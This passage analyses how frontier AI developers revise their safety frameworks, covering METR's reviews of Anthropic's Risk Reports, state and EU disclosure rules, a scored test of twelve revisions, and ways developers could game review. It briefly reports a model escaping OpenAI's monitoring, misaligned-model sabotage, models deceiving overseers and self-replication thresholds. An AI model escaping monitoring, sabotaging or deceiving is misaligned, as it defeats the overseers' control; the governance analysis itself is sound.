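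### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic's external reviews cover its Risk Reports, not revisions to its policy, but they give a good idea of what outsiders notice. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had exceeded what most of Anthropic's tests could measure, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

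METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults that only someone with the questionnaire could have found. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. The questionnaire's title and introduction also mentioned the safety level at stake, which METR thought might make employees more likely to give answers that ruled it out.

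Anthropic followed up with the five employees who initially gave a higher answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up could still have biased the result, since nobody questioned the employees who gave reassuring answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected to this claim in its original review, and in its updated review it assumes that Anthropic will correct it.

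METR also questioned the argument itself, on the grounds that even if AI can't fully automate research, it might do all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction, which could speed up progress enormously. An outside reviewer of a revised threshold could look for similar dangers that its wording doesn't cover.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Reviewers of a revision will also need their own evidence, because a company's documents may not be enough to show that even a sound change is safe.

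METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, describes a disagreement closer to the threshold. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, gives one reason. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public statement was true but didn't show readers how close to 2 the figure was. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

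The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. That delay may be acceptable for a report on existing models, but a developer couldn't reasonably wait that long for every contested revision.

### Who counts as independent

Anthropic's policy contains useful criteria for choosing reviewers, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve:

- they need significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and should know how such tests can mislead;
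- they should have reasons to be candid, so their revenue, reputation and success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies;
- the reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic;
- neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation, and they may not have family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff.

The word "entirely" is too loose, since a group that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could still qualify. A cap, perhaps a quarter of income from any one developer, would be easier to check. The criteria also don't cover reviewers who hope for a job at Anthropic, or who have financial interests in rival developers and might gain from a harsh review. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the ban on financial interests needs an exception for small holdings through index funds, or it could disqualify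 reviewers because of their pensions.

A reviewer's independence also depends on its contract. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR said it wanted future terms to allow only redactions. According to METR, the terms for the August review let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so.

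In the same month as that review, METR published a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because he thought the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for research methods but applies much less to a policy revision, which will become public anyway, so a review of one should need few redactions.

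### The activation reported in November 2026

External review depends on knowing whether a threshold has been reached, and Anthropic's recent filings show how unclear that can be. Techkoll's 19 November report that the company had activated part of its policy relied only on the headline and opening lines of a Financial Times story.

Anthropic's stock-market filings, which Zinner quotes, probably explain the Financial Times report. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, and that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding it. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement by 12 November. If the Financial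 Times was describing this determination, Anthropic applied an existing rule and didn't revise its policy.

The consequences are less clear than the word "activated" suggests. The compulsory outside review of redacted Risk Reports and the duties to delay in Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" models. But the November determination was about the pace of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore maintain both that it has met the threshold and that it has no highly capable model.

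In the AI test, a threshold should count as reached as soon as the developer determines that it has been met, whether by one model or through a general trend. This could matter soon, because UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering a policy update. A revision that tightens the policy could go through the fast lane, but any yes answer involving the automated research threshold would now need external review.

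### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union have rules on changes to safety frameworks, all of which concern disclosure.

| Rule | What a change requires | Deadline | Outside review before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the modified framework and a justification, if the modification is material | 30 days | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same | 30 days | Not required |
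| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign its safety chapter | Give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework | Five business days after the company confirms the update | Not required |

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification for any material modification. It doesn't define "material", so a company could decide that a reworded threshold is immaterial and publish no justification. Regulators could fill that gap by treating a revision as material if the answer to any of the five questions is yes. Under the European rule, revisions reach a regulator fastest, but the AI Office receives the new text after the company has settled it.

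Audits, which Illinois legislators have taken up in SB 315, would help with revisions only if auditors compared each new framework with the old one, as well as checking the company's conduct against its current framework. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 includes an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary, so it can't compel a company to wait for a reviewer.

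The legal duties may also attach to the wrong document, which would let a developer weaken its main policy without modifying the one the law covers. OpenAI (2026) keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin charged that Anthropic's separate compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to keep ambitious promises out of a legal document, since a company that risked a fine for each one would make fewer.

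Legislators could close much of this gap by applying the duty to every published safety commitment and requiring notice 30 days before a material change, instead of up to 30 days after it. Outsiders would then have time to object, even if they could not block the change.

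## The test applied to revisions from 2024 to 2026

The rules for choosing a route look sensible on invented cases, but real revisions are messier. A trial on twelve of them, which took effect between October 2024 and July 2026, follows four rules:

1. The scorer uses only published text, including change logs and announcements.
2. The baseline is the previous version of the same framework.
3. Each question gets one answer, and each revision gets a one-line reason. An edit that bears on several questions counts under the one it affects most directly.
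4. The five answers determine the route under the base design.

The trial has several weaknesses. One scorer gave every answer, although the test calls for two. The scorer also had hindsight, knowing for instance that Anthropic would declare its automated research threshold met in November 2026. The scorer had no access to developers' internal documents, so the trial can't detect a test protocol that became easier without public notice. The scorer found most changes through the developers' own logs and the clause comparisons in earlier sections, and could have missed a weakening that nobody logged. The yes answers are therefore more reliable than the no answers, especially for Google DeepMind's three revisions, which the scorer judged on their main changes rather than clause by clause.

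| Revision | Detection | Buffer | Safeguard | Authority | Exit | Route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cannot tell | External | Longer testing interval, no sixfold buffer, no board approval of tests |
| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | Yes | No | Cannot tell | No | No | External | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
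| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | No | No | Yes | No | No | External | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | External | Pledge to pause and state-level security no longer binding |
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No | External | Narrower definition of automated research |
| Anthropic 3.2 (April 2026) | No | No | No | No | No | Internal | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
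| Anthropic 3.3 (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Cannot tell | External | Novel weapons threshold harder to reach |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | External | Research threshold excludes steady progress; fewer staff see full reports |
| OpenAI version 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Yes | External | Persuasion dropped, audits optional, adjustment clause added |
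| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | External | Fixed testing schedule dropped, adoption tied to rivals |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No | No | No | No | No | Internal | Threshold for harmful manipulation added |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | No | No | No | No | No | Internal | Lower warning levels added |

No route depends on the five "cannot tell" answers. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a written case, which gives outsiders less to check, but it also promised to publish key information about its evaluations. In its log for version 3.3, Anthropic writes that it "refines" its approach to updates on individual models between Risk Reports, which leaves unclear whether the duty grew or shrank.

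Two of the five concern OpenAI. It had promised to release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that this wording could be applied to any level of danger. It is also unclear whether the board committee still receives the advisers' recommendations at the same time as management.

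### Anthropic's version 2.1

Anthropic described version 2.1 as a minor update that clarified which thresholds would need more than its ASL-3 safeguards. Much of the update made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

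That promise replaced the older one to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic argued that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list at each upgrade. The argument is reasonable, but a company can do that without writing a test for any threshold. If the tests don't exist when a model reaches the next threshold, nobody will notice, so the answer to the detection question is yes.

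The old promise would have required Anthropic to have tests for ASL-4 by the time it first applied its ASL-3 protections, which it did on 22 May 2025, 52 days after version 2.1 took effect. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4, so it evidently had some tests for the higher level, and the practical loss was probably small.

Anthropic also split its research threshold in two, with one part for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and the other for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. When it announced version 2.0, Anthropic expected that a model able to do complex AI research independently would need tighter security, possibly ASL-4 or higher. Version 2.1 requires ASL-3 security for entry-level automation and at least ASL-4 for dramatic acceleration. The answer to the safeguard question is "cannot tell", because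 the earlier "possibly" makes it unclear whether the security requirement for entry-level automation went down.

Reviewers would probably have approved version 2.1 but asked Anthropic to keep some deadline for the tests. On 31 March, Anthropic could have adopted the new weapons threshold and the promise to reconsider, and sent reviewers only the deleted promise and the split. A 45-day review would have finished on 15 May, a week before the release that brought ASL-3 into use.

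### Anthropic's version 3.4

The contents pages of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4 list the same sections in the same order. But between those versions, Anthropic reworded two thresholds, changed who sees full Risk Reports and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. One of the threshold changes and the change in who sees the reports came in version 3.4.

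The exclusion of steady or slowing progress from the automated research threshold matters when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose AI capabilities improved by 16 points on some index last year. This year they would improve by only 8 points without AI's help, perhaps because new chips are scarce, but AI doubles that to 16. Under version 3.1, a developer could have counted this as crossing the threshold because AI had doubled the rate of progress. Under version 3.4 it can't, because progress is no faster than last year.

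The change makes sense if the danger is that capabilities outrun safeguards, because a steady pace leaves as much time to prepare as before. But a developer in that position relies on AI for half its progress and would be far more exposed to sabotage by the models doing that work. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned models covers some of this concern, but a reviewer should have asked whether it covers all of it.

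The new clause may have made no difference so far. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is real acceleration, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after version 3.4 took effect. The clause will matter more if progress levels off while AI does a growing share of the research.

Version 3.4's reporting changes help outsiders by adding notices of redactions but hurt them because fewer staff see the full report. Dividing an external review among several reviewers could hurt outsiders further. If a report has four parts and each of two reviewers reads two of them, the reviewers can check only two of the six pairs of parts for contradictions.

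A gain on one clause doesn't cancel a loss on another, so the answer to the exit question is yes. Anthropic could have adopted the redaction notices immediately and sent the rest to review.

### Google DeepMind's three revisions

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version dropped both figures and promised only to test its most powerful models "regularly". Google DeepMind could still adjust the tests if progress made its safety buffer inadequate, and it still promised a warning before a model reached a critical level, so the answer to the buffer question is no. But outsiders can no longer tell when a round of tests is late, and a longer gap between rounds lets a capability go undetected for longer.

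Google DeepMind also removed its threshold for autonomy, which covered models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Anthropic had changed the same capability from a threshold to a checkpoint in October 2024, and OpenAI moved it to its research categories in April 2025. Three developers had downgraded this capability within six months. Each change was defensible because models at the time weren't good at it, but a screener at one company would have seen only one of the three. Reviewers who work for several developers could much more easily notice the pattern and ask who was still testing for the capability.

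The answer to the exit question is yes, because Google DeepMind added a passage on collective action. It wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what others did. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later and drew much more criticism. OpenAI's adjustment clause requires evidence about a rival and a public announcement before the company relies on it, but Google DeepMind's passage requires neither.

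The same version also improved the framework. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each critical capability, set out a procedure for approving safeguards before deployment and began to address models that might deceive their overseers. It could have adopted these changes without waiting for a review of the weaker clauses.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Its April 2026 update introduced lower warning levels. Neither revision appears to remove anything, so both would go through the internal route, which only requires the developer to record its reasons and publish a redline.

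### Why xAI and Meta are missing from the table

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a full framework that August, about three months after its own deadline. The draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it never bound the company. The baseline is the version in force, and a draft isn't in force, which makes the August text a first version and not a revision.

This leaves a gap, because a developer can win praise for a strict draft and then adopt a lenient final text without answering any questions. The simplest fix is to treat a draft as a baseline if the developer publishes it under its own name and invites the public to judge it.

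The August text also shows that the test can do little about a weak starting point. xAI set itself a limit that a model's lying rate must be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. If xAI lowered the limit to 45%, all five answers would be no, although a model that lied 44% of the time could still meet the limit.

By September 2025, Meta had published only its February 2025 framework, so there were no two versions to compare. That framework defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, and anyone screening a later version should look closely at that word. If another company has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model may not uniquely enable the scenario. The first version therefore already contains something close to an exit condition, and a second version that spelled it out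 would look like a clarification.

### What the counts suggest about the design

The test sends nine of the twelve revisions to external review, three through the internal route and none to the board. None goes to the board because developers mostly rewrite rules that are about to apply to them. Versions 2.2 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy each got a single yes and would have gone to the board if they had not involved a threshold that was near or already reached. For these twelve revisions, the base design gave the same results as the simpler rule that any yes requires external review.

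That is a reason to consider the simpler rule, but not a decisive one. Twelve revisions from three developers are a small sample, and the developers chose what to change without a screening test in place. If a board route were available, they might make more small changes to distant thresholds.

Anthropic's versions 2.0 and 3.0 and OpenAI's second framework each replaced all or most of the previous framework. Each received five answers of yes or "cannot tell", while none of the other nine revisions received more than two. For a full rewrite, the five answers therefore only confirm that reviewers are needed, and reviewers learn much more from the inventory of old commitments.

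#### Revisions that developers called minor

Anthropic described versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 as minor, but all three got a yes on the screening test and go to external review. Three cases are too few to establish how often revisions labelled minor weaken something. Even if only 37% did, there would be about a one in twenty chance of all three doing so. The cases do suggest that a developer's label shouldn't decide whether a revision goes to external review.

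Two of the three, versions 2.1 and 2.2, also came shortly before Anthropic needed to apply the wording. Anthropic may have been reading its policy carefully because it was about to use it. That would explain the timing without bad faith, and it also means late revisions will be common at any developer.

#### The most frequent yes

The detection question drew a yes in eight of the twelve revisions.

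| Question | Yes | Cannot tell | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Exit | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Safeguard | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Buffer | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Authority | 2 | 1 | 9 |

In four of the eight, Anthropic had reworded a threshold, and the scorer compared the new wording with the reading of the old wording under which a model would reach the threshold soonest. A screener who accepted Anthropic's account of what it had always meant might have cleared version 3.1 entirely. The result for version 2.2 also depends on one answer, but that answer comes directly from the footnote's text and is hard to dispute. A second scorer would therefore be most useful on reworded thresholds.

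Several revisions that improved a framework still triggered review, most clearly Anthropic's version 2.1, OpenAI's second framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 version. Sending them for review would have been a mistake only if it had delayed the improvements, and each developer could have adopted most of those separately. This would have been hardest for OpenAI, because its new structure and its deletions depended on each other.

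#### The load on reviewers

Nine external reviews in just under 21 months is about 5.2 a year. One team that took 52 days over each, as METR did with its first Risk Report review, would be busy about 74% of the time, and the queueing formula gives an average wait of 148 days. Revisions also arrive in bunches, and four of the nine came within about 100 days in spring 2025. One team would have needed 208 days to review those four. These figures cover only three developers, so the test would need at least two teams from the start.

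#### Changes outside the numbered versions

Anthropic also changed commitments in 2026 without issuing a new version. In March it posted an updated policy on how staff can report breaches. Anthropic says the update adds channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. It replaced or removed goals in its Roadmap in April and October after meeting them, and announced the 14-day wait at the end of November. Each of these changes appears to get five noes on the test.

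The reporting policy would still have broken a rule of the internal route, which requires a developer to publish a redline when it adopts a change. Anthropic released the policy to staff in February but did not make it public until 24 March. A delay of a few weeks does little harm when the change is an improvement, but the same delay would keep the public from knowing about a weakening.

### Where critics and the scores part

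Version 3.0's five yeses mean only that an outsider should examine the revision, so they are compatible with GovAI's partly favourable verdict. GovAI did examine the revision, but after it had taken effect.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity by someone at Anthropic, poses a harder problem for the scoring. It defends version 3.0 by arguing that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Readers nonetheless got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to its commitments. On this view, version 3.0 withdrew less than critics thought.

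If the warning about rivals was there from the start, version 2.0 didn't add it, and the scorer was right not to count it as a new exit condition. The point doesn't help Anthropic with version 3.0. Every developer can revise its framework, so if that power excused a revision, no revision could ever get a yes. Until Anthropic used that power, the text in force still required it to pause when safeguards weren't ready, subject to its footnote about rivals.

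Opinions on OpenAI's 2025 framework differ more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the new version more sensible than the old one. Under the 2023 plan, OpenAI would have checked safeguards by running dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. The paper points out that safeguards usually work against direct requests but fail against jailbreaks, so those tests would have shown very little. The 2025 framework assesses whether safeguards are robust and also covers the risk that a model misbehaves inside the company. These changes didn't affect the score because the five questions cover only losses.

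The critic and the scorer read two clauses in opposite ways. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but in 2025 it promised outside evaluation only where it thinks a deployment warrants it. The critic calls the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old promise. The critic also welcomes the adjustment clause because OpenAI would at least have to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards. The scorer answers yes to the exit question for both clauses.

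The disagreement arises because the critic is asking a different question: what OpenAI will do. The critic expects management to do as it likes whatever its advisers or board think, and so attaches little value to the text. If that is right, screening the text protects nobody directly. But the critic could not have shown that OpenAI broke its audit promise if the promise had not been in writing. If a company replaces a promise it was ignoring with an optional one, its behaviour is no worse than before, but critics can no longer call it a breach.

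thezvi supports the yes on OpenAI's buffer from a different direction. The 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the 2025 one kept only the top two. He acknowledges the argument for the cut, which is that every OpenAI model is at least Low, nearly every good one is at least Medium, and OpenAI could release Medium models anyway. He still thinks the lower levels helped people judge how capable a model was.

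Losing the Medium rating also affects the buffer. Outsiders could tell from a Medium rating that a model had moved into the range below High, whereas "not High" covers both a harmless model and one about to cross the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI mentions no safety buffer and hardly mentions forecasting, which the old framework handled better.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff now write a separate Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews with the report on capabilities before advising on a release. A reviewer would weigh this addition against the missing levels. It gives the advisers more to read, but it doesn't tell the public how close a model is to High.

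### Do small steps add up?

No independent body with the power to ask for changes has reviewed any version of Anthropic's policy as a whole before it took effect. The anchor baseline is therefore version 1.0, from September 2023. Rescoring against that version shows a fault in the anchor rule.

A yes in either comparison counts. Anthropic has never restored the sixfold buffer, so every later version gets a yes on the buffer question when compared with version 1.0. Version 3.2 would therefore go to external review, although it only gave the Trust new powers. A developer that had weakened its framework once would need outside approval for every later change, including improvements, until it submitted the whole text to a full review. This would fill the review queue with revisions that nobody needs to examine, though some people might welcome the pressure on developers.

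To fix this problem, the comparison with the anchor should cover only the commitments that the revision changes, and a yes should count only if the revision moves one of them further from the anchor. Version 3.2 then returns to the internal route, and no other route in the table changes.

Every revision in the table that weakened something got a yes on its own, so no weakening made in small steps has yet gone undetected with the ordinary baseline. An older baseline would still have shown reviewers how far the definition of automated research moved in the 134 days between versions 3.0 and 3.4. The last redline shows only one added clause. A comparison with version 3.0 shows that, on one reading of the first definition, a company whose researchers had become twice as productive could have met it while falling far short of the latest.

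GovAI read the whole policy for its analysis of version 3.0. If that counted as the full independent review, version 3.0 would become the new anchor, and later comparisons would no longer show the loss of the pledge to pause. The anchor should reset only after the developer has requested a review, given the reviewers access to internal documents, and published a reply to their objections.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

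On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dates from 2023. The test still uses the April 2025 version as the baseline and the 2023 text as the anchor. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by 1 December.

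OpenAI has meanwhile put many new requirements into blog posts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and tighter limits on internet access. The company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Before the breach, it monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

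These posts are public promises that add to the framework, so they belong to the baseline. The rewrite could be much stricter than the April 2025 text and still reduce a safeguard that OpenAI announced in August. A screener would need an inventory of the commitments in the 2025 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework and at least four posts published between August and November. For each question, the screener would look for specific changes:

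- Detection: whether the definition of Critical cyber capability changes now that Astra meets it, and what prompts a test of a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release.
- Buffer: whether a forecast that a model will reach Critical still calls for extreme caution.
- Safeguard: whether the new monitoring covers the same work, with the same deadlines.
- Authority: whether the Safety Advisory Group sees every case or only those that staff choose to bring to it.
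- Exit: whether the adjustment clause survives, and whether OpenAI commits itself to safety cases or keeps them as an aspiration.

The safeguard answer will need the closest reading. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after the system flags it, and longer overall if the system flags it late. Constantin's report describes the first limit as 30 minutes after the activity, which is stricter than the limit OpenAI set. If the new framework repeats OpenAI's wording, the safeguard won't have weakened, though some readers will think it has.

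"Aim" and "expected" are also soft verbs. The monitoring is expensive, so there will be constant pressure to do less of it. A framework that turned both time limits into firm requirements would be a clear improvement. One that promised monitoring "proportionate to risk" would get a "cannot tell", because OpenAI's own estimate of the risk failed in July.

Astra has already reached the Critical cyber threshold, so under the threshold rule a single yes answer related to cybersecurity would be enough to require external review. Because much of the framework is likely to change, the rewrite would avoid review only if it removed nothing.

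The 105 days between the announcement and 1 December are enough for two 45-day reviews. OpenAI has said it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. It could do that most usefully by giving them the draft and the inventory before it adopts the text, while keeping the safeguards it has already announced in force.

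## How a developer could game the test

A developer that wanted to avoid outside review could answer the five questions falsely, but readers can check the answers against the published redline. Nine other methods would work better because they are harder to notice. The texts of real frameworks leave room for several of these methods, but they don't show that any developer has used one on purpose.

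| Method | What it defeats | Trace it leaves | Can a reader of published texts catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a change a clarification | Any question, most often the detection question | A redline beside a log entry that calls the change minor | Yes |
| Redefining a term | Every question about a clause that uses the term | A changed definition, or nothing if the framework never defined the term | Sometimes |
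| Splitting a weakening into small steps | The detection and buffer questions, and the rule that two yeses need external review | A run of small redlines | Yes |
| Burying a weakening in a full rewrite | Mostly the safeguard and exit questions | A line in the old version with no counterpart in the new one | Yes, with effort |
| Moving a commitment to another document | All five, if the baseline leaves that document out | A deletion | Only if the other document is public |
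| Writing vague commitments from the start | All five, because there is little to weaken | The vague wording | The vagueness, but not a breach |
| Changing practice and leaving the text alone | All five, because nobody asks them | None | No |
| Revising just before a launch | The review, by putting the reviewers under pressure | Two dates close together | Yes |
| Choosing friendly reviewers | The external route | The reviewers' names, but not the names of those the developer passed over | Rarely |

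### Labels, definitions and small steps

If a screener accepts a developer's claim that a change is only a clarification, the answers to all five questions become no. In its log entry for version 3.1, Anthropic applied that label both to a harmless reminder that it may pause whenever it sees fit and to the reworded threshold for automated research.

A screener can compare the new text with the strictest reading of the old one, and can also run a blind reading. Ten people who know the field but haven't seen the revision apply the old sentence to a few invented cases. If at least three of them read it the stricter way, outsiders had reason to expect the stricter protection, and the revision removes it. The developer can rebut this with a dated record showing that its staff already used the looser reading.

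Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty telling editorial changes from substantive ones. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for inspectors, exempts purely editorial changes to a plant's safety report, but not corrections that change the basis of the licence.

A changed definition can weaken clauses that don't appear in the redline. The same guide warns that an operator who only searches the safety report for certain words may miss a change's indirect effects on other equipment. A developer who changes a definition should therefore publish a list of the clauses that use the term. The list doesn't help with undefined terms, such as "significantly more capable" in Anthropic's policy, because staff can apply them differently without editing the framework.

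The comparison with the anchor baseline eventually detects small steps in one commitment, but it may miss steps spread over several. At ninefold annual growth, a developer can safely cut its buffer from sixfold to fourfold or extend its testing interval from six months to eight, but not both. If it cuts the buffer in March and extends the interval in April, and the threshold is more than a year away, each revision gets one yes and goes to the board. The anchor comparison covers only the commitments that a revision changes, so it doesn't detect the combination.

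The developer should therefore add up the yes answers for each capability over any 12-month period, so that the April revision goes to external review. The developer could still adopt improvements separately, since they don't add to the count.

### Rewrites and second documents

A developer could hide a weakened commitment in a rewrite. An inventory of every old commitment would help expose it, but the developer compiles the inventory and could leave commitments out. If the old framework contains 150 commitments and the inventory omits ten, a reviewer who picks 20 of the 150 at random and looks for them in the inventory has a 77% chance of finding at least one omission. If the inventory omits only one, the chance is 13%. Sampling can therefore expose a careless inventory, but reliably finding a single well-chosen omission requires someone to check the whole old text.

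A developer can also move a commitment into a document that the test doesn't cover. Two developers, including Anthropic, now have a second document they could use this way. Just before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other legal requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said developers would face fines for failing to meet the commitments in their frameworks. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably carries no such penalty.

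OpenAI's two documents cover different dangers. The Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI stopped managing manipulation when it dropped persuasion in 2025. The removal of persuasion might not be apparent from the newer document alone.

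The second document has an innocent explanation, since laws require particular contents in a particular form, and here it has widened the list of dangers. But a developer could delete a promise from its main framework, point to a similar sentence in the legal one, and later soften that sentence under a different procedure. Including both documents in the baseline mostly prevents this. The developer should also publish a register that lists where each commitment appears and states that the stricter wording applies where two texts differ. Moving a promise would then count as deleting it from one place and adding it in another, and the screener would compare the two wordings.

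Public archives also make the test harder to game. Anthropic moves a Roadmap goal to a public page once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" the goal, but Anthropic decides which changes are meaningful. Archiving every change would remove the need for that judgement.

Outside monitors can catch silent edits. ConductAtlas (2026), which logs successive versions of company pages, detected a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 10 September. OpenAI had only reformatted the title and removed a loading indicator. The framework itself is in a separate file linked from that eight-sentence page, so a monitor has to track the file as well.

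### Vague promises and unwritten changes

A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards may never need to revise that promise. thezvi reads version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a plan of action whose central principle is trust, because so much depends on a "strong argument" and the company can change its contents at any time.

The test penalizes vague wording only when a developer revises it, because the screener compares the new text with the strictest reading of the old. A developer that wants to replace a vague clause with a precise one will therefore often get a yes, as Anthropic did with version 3.1, and may decide to leave the clause vague. To avoid this, the developer could add the precise clause immediately through the fast lane and keep the vague one in force until reviewers agree to delete it.

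Vague commitments need checking when a developer first adopts them. For each new clause, the developer could name evidence that would show a breach. If it can't, the clause would go on a separate list of intentions so that nobody mistakes it for a commitment.

A developer could avoid the test entirely by changing its practice without changing the text of its framework, because the screener would have no revision to screen. Anthropic disclosed a mild case in its October 2024 self-review. Its first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. In its latest round of testing, Anthropic had used different tasks, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It believed the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and it may well have been right. It then amended the policy to remove the ambiguity.

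The swap would have counted as a revision under the AI test because the baseline includes evaluation protocols. Running both sets of tasks on the same model would have largely answered the detection question. But outsiders learned about the swap only because Anthropic reported it. The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team was also about a change that didn't show up in a redline.

NRC staff faced this problem after they recognised in 1995 that the operator of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had refuelled it in ways that its safety analysis didn't cover. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) sets out the staff's position that an operator who finds a fault and doesn't fix it at the first available opportunity has made a "de facto change", and must evaluate that change as if the operator had proposed it. The NRC's 2001 guide also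 calls for a review if an operator expects to leave a temporary alteration in place for more than 90 days with the reactor running.

An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, under which a departure from the framework counts as a revision if it lasts more than 30 days or into the next model release. The developer would then have to restore the old practice or submit the new one for screening.

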